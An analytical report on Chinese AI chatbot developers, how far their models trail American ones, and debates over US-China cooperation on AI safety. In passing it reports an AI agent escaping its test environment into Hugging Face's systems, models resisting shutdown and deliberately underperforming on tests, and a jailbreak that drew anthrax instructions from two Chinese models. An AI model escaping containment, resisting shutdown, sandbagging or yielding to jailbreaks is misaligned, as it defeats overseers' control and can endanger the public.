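# Chinese AI chatbot developers and international dialogue on AI safety

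## The Chinese companies that make AI chatbots and how good their models are

Chinese AI chatbot developers are companies in mainland China that train their own general-purpose language models and offer them to the public, businesses and programmers. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are the largest; DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are younger and often better known abroad. Their best models are some months behind the best American ones but usually cost much less to use, and many are free to download. Since 2023 the Chinese government has also joined international meetings on the dangers of advanced AI, and in September 2026 it agreed with Washington to hold bilateral talks on the subject. Observers disagree about the value of China's participation in these meetings. Much of the disagreement is about motives and promises, but some is about how close these companies are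 to building the kind of system the meetings are about, which tests can partly settle.

### Chatbots, models and agents

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights or parameters. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, has about 753 billion parameters, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). The developer trains the model by having computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until it predicts text well, then adjusts them further to make its answers useful. Many products can use the same model. Programmers can send requests to it from their own software through an API (application programming interface), and they pay by the token, a small piece of text.

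An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run a program. The surrounding software executes the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or has failed.

A model is open-weight when its developer publishes its weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society report on the World AI Conference (WAIC) held in Shanghai each July, points out that the training data and methods often stay private. Publication is irreversible in practice because the developer cannot recall copies that other people hold. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls. A frontier model, open or closed, is about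 as capable as the best that exist at the time, so the term covers different models every few months.

The international meetings deal with the severe risks that AI could help people mount large cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons, manipulate people on a mass scale, or escape human control. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct. In July 2026, an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In her Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg traces the current alarm about agents to that incident and adds that Chinese companies, too, have put significantly more resources into agents.

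### The developers

China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count that Thorbecke cites, but very few are relevant to this report. Graylin and colleagues write that the WAIC exhibition floor had more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later.

The large internet companies build models alongside older, profitable businesses. Alibaba, which runs online shops and a cloud-computing service, makes the Qwen models. Its newest large model, Qwen 4, is closed, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a lukewarm reception among users. The much smaller Qwen 3.8-27B is open-weight and can often run on a user's own machine. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, makes the chatbot Doubao, which has about 380 million monthly users according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.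 ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users, and its monthly count would be higher still. Tencent, which operates the messaging service WeChat, trains its own models and is also one of the two biggest outside investors in DeepSeek, a competitor. The other companies in this group are Baidu, which runs a search engine, and Xiaomi, which makes phones.

Among the start-ups, DeepSeek of Hangzhou did the most to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed nearly as well as the leading American models, and the company said it cost a small fraction as much to train. After the release, the chip maker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value in a day. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which was then the largest open-weight model and runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It released V4.1 Flash in September.

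Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3 topped the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a model-ranking service, within hours of its release in July 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that it was the first Chinese model to do so. At the end of November, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the highest score of any Chinese model and of any open-weight model worldwide.

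Z.ai, also in Beijing, has close ties to Tsinghua University. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, credits some of Z.ai's GLM models jointly to the company and the university. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai lose money, according to the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis reported by Exame. MiniMax and StepFun, two Shanghai start-ups, also train their own models.

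### Is DeepSeek partly state-owned?

Graylin writes in the Asia Society report that DeepSeek "is now partially state-owned and has no conventional business model". The first claim is literally true but could mislead, because the state's stake at the time was tiny.

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and owned nearly 90 percent of it. In its first funding round, around June, the company raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang himself put in around $3 billion. A government-backed fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, put in about $150 million, much less than it had first planned, according to the unnamed insiders behind Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. At that valuation,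 $150 million buys roughly 0.3 percent of the company. DeepSeek never announced the round, but one public document supports the price. A luggage maker told the stock exchange in July that a fund in which it had invested had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, and AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* works out from this a value of about 351 billion yuan. (The $67 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

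Unlike other outside investors, the state fund was allowed to invest directly and keep its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The others had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up.

In the second round, in October, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, about twice its original target. State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. In July, Reuters had reported a planned valuation of about 500 billion yuan for the round. If that valuation held, the state investors' roughly 28 billion yuan bought about 5 percent of the company itself. The true figure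 could be a little higher, since the article lists the chip makers SMIC and CXMT separately from the state investors, and both have large state shareholders.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) confirms part of this from company registration records, which list the state-controlled China Mobile and China Telecom as investors in the partnership set up for the round. If that partnership works like the first one, these companies have invested in DeepSeek but have no vote. So the state is a small shareholder and Liang still appears to be in charge. Graylin also believes that investors expect the state to support DeepSeek in the long run. No filing could confirm his judgement of the market, but it may be a better guide to DeepSeek's relationship with the state than the shareholding is.

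Graylin reports that central and local governments also want equity in other start-ups, and that those planning to sell abroad often resist because a state shareholder puts off foreign customers.

### Why they publish weights, and how they earn money

Most of the Chinese developers publish their best models, unlike the leading American companies. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they did so mainly for commercial reasons and that the government had not pressed them to close their models. They said Alibaba's move towards closed models was also a business decision.

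A foreign company that would hesitate to send its data to a server in China can run an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines, adapt it and keep it, and nobody can switch it off. Users of Fable 5, then the newest model of the American company Anthropic, had no such protection. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using it, and Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everyone. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the next day. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* noted that the new model was beyond the US government's control and cost less than a tenth as much to use as Fable 5. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about one eleventh as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input text and about one thirty-fifth as much for output text.

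The drawback of publishing a model is that any cloud company whose use the licence permits can run it and charge for access. Developers still earn fees from customers who prefer to buy access directly from them, and many customers have little choice but to buy it from some company because large models are hard to run. Kimi K3's file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which summarises a September report by Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser.

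Graylin reports that text chatbots and general assistants earn little revenue within China, though Chinese customers do pay for video generation, and that demand from abroad now drives growth. He bases this on what people in the industry told him in Shanghai, not on published accounts, but it is consistent with other evidence. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and some of DeepSeek's new investors have been pushing it to find more ways to charge users.

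Usage abroad has grown. The best numbers come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers reach hundreds of models. *Chinese AI models gain global users* (Li, 2026), a July article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that weekly requests to Chinese models on OpenRouter had exceeded those to American ones for 11 straight weeks. Chinese models had also accounted for more than 30 percent of the tokens used by US companies there every week since early February, with a peak of 46 percent, up from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and said its AI spending fell to nearly half its peak. China Daily has reason to choose flattering statistics, but Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found a similar pattern in August, when seven of OpenRouter's ten most used models were Chinese.

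OpenRouter's customers shop around, however, and are not typical of the whole market. A large share of tokens also doesn't mean a large share of revenue. Closed models took 96 percent of the revenue from models on the platform between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation. That share has probably fallen since, because most of the Chinese surge came later, but a company with such low prices can attract a lot of traffic and still earn little from it.

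This business model faces a threat from the US government and possibly another from the Chinese government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on companies that he judges guilty of stealing intellectual property. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks a US ban would badly damage Moonshot's and Z.ai's plans abroad and deepen their losses. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meeting with large technology companies about restricting foreign access to the most capable ones. These reports are hard to reconcile with what the laboratory heads told Graylin that month. He offers three possible explanations: the laboratories had not yet heard about the plan, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than a general end to open-weight releases.

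### How far behind the American frontier

Qian remarks in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the last year have kept finding Chinese models behind. Commentators have nevertheless described China as "catching up" for most of the past two years. The measurements all show a gap, but its size varies, partly because they measure different things.

The most quoted measure of model quality is the Intelligence Index, for which the research firm Artificial Analysis runs models through a wide range of benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) and combines the results into one number. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. The index is useful for comparing models on a given day but poor for tracking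 trends, because Artificial Analysis sometimes replaces some of the tests. In early September the best open-weight model was only three points behind the best closed one. The gap has since grown to eighteen points, partly because of new American models and partly because of new tests on which Chinese models do worse, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

Percentage gaps are an even worse measure, because they depend on the scale used. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, follows open-weight models on a version of an Artificial Analysis index that he keeps fixed so that old and new models can be compared. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a Japanese summary of his work. Within about a week, the same two models were 28 percent apart on one scale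 and 8 percent apart on the other. Headlines about a gap of a few percent deserve the same caution. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, Bloomberg Intelligence gave 6 percent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave "around 3 percent" in October. None of these percentages shows how much less a Chinese model can do, which depends on the task. On one test of long programming jobs, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26, while on a test of shorter work at the command line they scored 81 and 85.

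A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in scores. It is the time between the release of the first American model to reach a given score and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

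Epoch AI's better-known figure of four months, from May 2026, is the average lag since January between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, whatever their country. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points. The result is relevant to China because Chinese models were among the strongest open ones, with Kimi K2.6 scoring 151.6 and GLM-5.1 scoring 149.9, against 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. But it leaves out closed Chinese models, and the lag would shrink if an American company published a stronger open model. The scores are also imprecise, as Epoch's margins of error for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167) overlap. Mozilla's September estimate of 4.4 months also compares open models with closed ones, but by the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

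In July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. NDTV's article presents this as a finding about AI in general, but the estimate covers only two models and one kind of task. It is more useful than any general index for judging the severe risk of hacking, but it gives no information about biology or persuasion.

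The American lead is larger than these counts suggest, for two reasons. First, developers can train their models towards tests whose questions are public, even without meaning to. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions stay secret. He published this before GLM-5.2 came out, but a US government study in May found a similar gap, and the Hindustan Times article reports signs of the same pattern in early private tests of GLM-5.2. Second, release dates understate the lead, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese ones tend to release quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead to account for this. That figure is the article's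 own estimate, and it is hard to check because companies keep their unreleased models secret.

The newest estimates, from November and December, mostly put the lag at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 that found this lag, ChinaTalk gives the same range, and 80,000 Hours says six and a half months. These estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk takes its number largely from Epoch. Raschka found a shorter lag. On the day of its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was 64 days old, and most open-weight models he has followed were two to six months behind. Tom's Hardware also mentions a projection that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, because Washington has recently made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have tightened their defences against distillation,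 the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

How much those changes will matter depends on how Chinese developers have kept up so far. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk relies on, calculates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation has closed about half of that gap, or some six and a half months. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation, and the evidence behind the estimate is thin. If the estimate is roughly right, the Chinese lag should widen as the defences take hold, and the releases of early 2027 will be the first real test.

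The best-supported estimate of Chinese models' lag is currently six or seven months on general tests. The lag is probably longer on private tests and, as of July, somewhat shorter on cyber tasks. This is short enough to matter for the severe risks. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic built Claude Mythos. 80,000 Hours calls it the first model to raise serious national security concerns and expects China to have an equally capable one within months. If the Chinese model's developer publishes the weights, as most Chinese developers have so far, anyone with the hardware will be able to run it.

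## The view that China and its developers are becoming partners on severe risks

People who hope for cooperation with China base their case on dangers like the release of an open-weight Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Few of them claim that China is trustworthy or that its rivalry with the United States is ending.

People who hold this view argue that severe risks cross borders, and that the companies making the most capable models are nearly all American or Chinese. They add that officials, scientists and companies in both countries now name the same risks. They conclude that agreements on how to test models and handle incidents would serve both governments, even while the two compete.

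### The 2023 case for inviting China

British ministers made the first half of this argument in 2023, while defending their decision to invite China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first global meeting of its kind. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that "AI does not respect borders" and that a serious strategy must at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said in a statement quoted in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* that the government could not protect the British public from AI's risks while excluding one of the leading nations. The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, told City A.M. that a world with one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everyone else "would not be safe".

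Liz Truss, a former prime minister, objected that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Horsfall conceded in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Truss might be right, but still supported inviting China.

China then signed the summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that those who had thought an agreement with China impossible "were wrong". This didn't answer Truss, who had doubted that China would keep an agreement once it signed one. Sunak himself described the declaration as a statement about the nature of the risks, and a country can hardly break such a statement. The case for inviting China was sound, but it rested on the size of the danger and China's importance, so it gave no reason to expect anything in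 particular from China afterwards.

### Why both countries are exposed

Advocates of cooperation have more evidence now than Sunak did. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) notes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. He expects Chinese models to match them soon, and a criminal can misuse a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Singer, who works on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had made a similar case to the British government two years earlier. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) argued that no government wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or wants an AI system in its army or power grid that lies to its developers.

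Runaway agents could also lead one government to mistake an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered the intrusion.

The least disputed part of the argument is that only two countries matter for now, and a Chinese lag of six or seven months is consistent with it. But this is true only of making models, not of using them. The US and Chinese governments could together reach nearly every frontier developer before a release. After an open-weight release, they would have to deal with every user, so an agreement would have to take effect earlier, at the testing stage.

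### Chinese officials and scientists on loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that superhuman AI built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In July 2026 it published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of statements meant to show that China wants to coordinate on the problem. At the World AI Conference that month, Xi Jinping said countries must keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

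The scientists in the collection go further. Andrew Yao, the only winner from China of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, said that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

MIRI updated the collection in October and added what may be its best piece of evidence, a passage from version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance from TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards. The committee warns that AI systems which improve themselves may develop faster than people can foresee or control. It lists deception and disobedience among the risks of models, and it discusses reports of models that resisted being shut down or deliberately did badly on tests. These details are stronger evidence of familiarity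 with the research than a diplomat's use of the phrase "human control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open models in the framework's previous version.

MIRI picked these quotations to make a point, however, and they vary in strength. Several, including one from Premier Li Qiang, are only general calls for global governance. In the July edition, MIRI introduced Xi's words as a warning "that AI could escape human control", but it removed that description in October. Xi also used the speech to promise cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). The collection is good evidence that senior people in China know about these risks and think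 them worth mentioning in public. It can't show how highly they prioritise the risks, and it has no entry from a company that makes chatbots.

### The argument from convergence

The main argument that Chinese developers are becoming partners comes from *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). In May 2024, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Z.ai was the only Chinese developer among them. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of promises. Singer compared the two texts and found similar promises, sometimes in identical words. For example, both commit companies to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

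Singer says China wrote its own version instead of just signing the original because an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. He says this is why a domestic project often comes shortly before China joins an international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Singer adds that voluntary pledges can become law. The industry alliance behind the 2024 promises had drafted recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

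That precedent is weaker than it looks, because those rules dealt with online information, which the Chinese state already wanted to control. It may not be as keen to regulate biological risks. Singer also concedes that the Seoul Commitments are built around red lines, levels of risk that a developer promises not to cross, while the Chinese promises are not. He suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy.

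Better evidence of convergence came from testing. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a procedure for managing severe risks, along with results from tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) report in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the laboratory used test software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a growing resemblance to American and British work in both the risks studied and the methods. This shows that Chinese researchers can do such tests and want to. But the Shanghai AI Lab is not one of the companies that make the widely used chatbots, and its tests place no obligations on those companies.

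DeepSeek, one of those companies, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that lists its key risks as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Western developers worry about much the same risks, so the claim that Chinese companies name the same ones is now true of at least one of the most important. The policy also sorts unreleased models into three tiers of risk and sets out how the company approves a release. It is only a day old, so nobody can yet know how DeepSeek will apply it.

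### What the two governments could agree on

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) contains the most developed proposal, which Sheehan, also at Carnegie, calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because its security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange methods that help. He thinks the most valuable exchange would be about how to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator.

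Such an exchange could also teach a rival how to build the ability. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to compare the gains in safety and capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. No one can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to judge each case. Singer instead draws the line by subject. The two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, but not the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or any specialist biological knowledge they feed into models.

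Sheehan also expects each side to learn what the other is doing. Without any information, leaders in both countries will assume their rival has dropped all precautions and be tempted to do the same. He thinks Americans can also learn from China, because its regulators have required registration and testing for years without dramatically slowing the industry.

Talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024 failed. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted an end to export controls on chips. He believes China's investment in safety since then makes a better conversation possible. A conservative commentator who met Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors this year reported in Townhall (2026) that they complained first about export controls and other restrictions, and only then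 asked to shift the conversation from competition to managed risk. Sheehan and Singer both reject trading chips for safety promises, and Sheehan says the United States should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a direct channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, and notes that they have no means of enforcement. Before the November round, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to the earlier Carnegie proposal.

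### A binding halt or shared good practice

MIRI wants far more than this. Its *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The treaty's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that used more than 10²² operations, and the treaty would ban training above 10²⁴. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, so the ban would cover any new model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation or more.

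MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that the halt in its proposed treaty might have to last for decades. To enforce it, countries would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored sites. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the larger training runs that the treaty still allowed. As a last resort, members could use cyber or military force against a project that broke the ban.

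Singer considers a grand bargain on AI "neither realistic nor desirable". Sheehan would treat any binding agreement as a bonus. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, takes a position in between. It expected no treaty from the September talks but wanted the two governments to start discussing how to slow AI development.

The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous superhuman AI is, not about China. If MIRI is right that such AI would probably be catastrophic whoever builds it, better tests will mainly help people see the catastrophe coming. If developers can learn to control these systems while building them, better tests in both countries would be very valuable and a halt would forgo large benefits. Sheehan admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

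For the next year or two, though, the proposals overlap. MIRI imagines governments moving toward its treaty in stages. They would start with limited exchanges of information and secure lines between senior officials, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each side can check.

### The objection that statements cost nothing

Truss's objection applies to nearly everything above. A government can warn about loss of control, and a company can sign a pledge, without either changing what it does. The advocates answer this objection in different ways.

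Sheehan replies that the kind of cooperation he has in mind doesn't need trust. He argues that Americans shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but that a detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. The Geneva meeting supports him, if awkwardly, because the Americans could see from the Chinese delegation what Beijing wanted. Still, a conversation is a better test of knowledge than of intentions. An expert delegation could fully understand a risk and go home to a government that had decided to accept it, and Sheehan grants that understanding doesn't guarantee action.

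MIRI would rely on inspection instead of trust. Advanced chips are easier to track than software because few companies can make them, and most are designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC on ASML's machines. Inspection is a good substitute for trust once a treaty exists, but it gives no reason to think that China would sign one. Since DeepSeek's V4 already runs on Huawei chips, Beijing would also have to open its own chip industry to inspectors.

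Singer replies that Communist Party documents carry more weight than speeches abroad because they guide officials at home. In 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set its long-term economic and social plans, called for a system to supervise AI safety. A study guide edited by Xi and three senior advisers then linked AI safety to national security. Scientists' warnings may also matter, because experts' ideas help to shape Chinese policy, a point that *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* takes from Sheehan.

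The results so far have been modest. Many observers expected the Third Plenum's decision to produce a body that would test frontier models. Instead, in February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that mainly talks to foreigners. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Elmgren and two colleagues judged that the government probably backed it mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. In October 2025, the same researchers reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

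The advocates have shown that cooperation could be worthwhile even if China is insincere, but not yet that China's words predict its behaviour. The more careful advocates acknowledge this. Elmgren and colleagues treat compliance with the commitments as a key indicator.

### What this view predicts

More speeches about human control would be weak evidence of partnership, since a government that cared only about its image would make them too. If China and its developers are becoming partners, we should expect them to start making sacrifices.

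The companies should publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could contribute to a severe risk, for their best models at or before release. Sooner or later, one of them should delay a model or keep its weights private because of such a result. DeepSeek's new tiers make this easier to check. If DeepSeek's models become as capable as Mythos and it never puts one in a higher tier, the policy is probably for show.

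If this view is right, the Chinese government would send technical experts to the talks and would not demand chips in return for safety. It would also do work that foreigners would hardly notice, such as giving CnAISDA its own staff to test Chinese models at home. Elmgren and colleagues say that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be even stronger evidence of the leadership's concern. The next time an AI agent causes serious trouble across a border, Beijing would use the incident channel early, even if the agent is Chinese.

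The halt MIRI hopes for would be possible only if China agreed to give notice of its large training runs and eventually let foreign inspectors see its chips. The Carnegie authors could consider an exchange of testing methods a success even if Beijing refused both, but MIRI could not.

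## The view that China takes part for status and political control

Sceptics think Beijing joined the international talks on AI safety mainly to raise its standing abroad and protect Communist Party rule. Few of them want to stop talking to China, and Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, even calls some cooperation necessary. The sceptics fear that foreigners will misread what China is offering.

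People who hold this view make three independent arguments: that "safety" in Chinese policy includes the safety of the Communist Party, that Beijing uses international bodies to write rules that suit it, and that nobody can check Chinese companies' promises because the companies can't speak freely about their own models.

One researcher, Alex Colville, supplies much of the evidence for this view. He wrote about AI for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, and now works at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The two organisations are therefore not fully independent sources when they agree.

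### What "safety" means in Chinese policy

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for the Party's security as well as the public's. Colville based an argument on this in a 2025 article for the China Media Project, partly in answer to Singer, who had found the Chinese Safety Commitments strikingly similar to Western ones. He noted that Chinese regulators' 2025 standard for what companies should test lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and that ten of the 17 companies that signed the commitments had contributed to it. He concluded that the signatories probably understood "safety" much as the regulators did, with political security first.

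Colville, Yang and colleagues' *Guided Intelligence*, a report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reprints sample test questions that appear to come from the committee behind the standard. One asks when someone could use the concept of human rights to destabilise a country. The only question about biological weapons asks how to accuse a country of developing them without evidence. A model could handle that question perfectly and still help someone make a biological weapon. In late 2025 Colville reported in another China Media Project article that a simple, well-known trick made DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max give instructions for producing anthrax. Both models are old now, but they came out under one of the world's strictest systems of AI regulation.

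The most senior official to state the Party's view was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in September 2026. He wrote in an essay that hostile uses of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). His main worry was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and bots to spread political rumours. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), Chen also calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers. According to Dima's *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (2026), Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, took the essay as a sign that China approaches AI safety talks as an adversary.

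Chen's use of the word is consistent with the Party's. In the essay *Ideological Security as National Security*, Tang, a researcher at the Central Party School, accuses the West of using ideas such as democracy and the rule of law to subvert the Party's hold on power. By that reasoning, a chatbot that spreads those ideas is a security problem.

But two governments can mean different things by "safety" and still agree on something. The difference would be a reason against cooperating if political control were crowding out work on severe risks, or if Beijing could present a joint statement on "safety" as foreign approval of its censorship. Negotiators can largely avoid the second problem by naming the danger they mean, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

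The crowding-out claim was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Thorbecke, in a September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review, writes that people still cite the early political controls as the centre of China's approach, but that the spread of agents has since changed Beijing's concerns. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. He cautions that it may be only the journal's own view, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down. DeepSeek's December policy also names the severe risks.

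Even Chen's essay covers some common ground, since he warns about AI that finds software flaws and writes programs to exploit them. A party preoccupied with control also has reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Colville is probably right about what most of the companies meant by "safety" in 2024, but that doesn't mean the two governments have nothing to agree on. He himself says that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

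### Using international bodies to write the rules

Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, opposed inviting China to the Bletchley summit in 2023. It cited China's conduct in other international bodies, especially those that set internet standards. China had tried to move this work to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which only governments can negotiate. Huawei promoted a new internet protocol that would let network operators read what people send, identify the sender and block delivery. Air Street also said China made company delegates take their phones into the ITU voting booth to prove they had voted correctly. At the first World Internet Conference, which China founded, delegates found a draft communiqué under their hotel doors after midnight and had until 8 a.m. to suggest changes.

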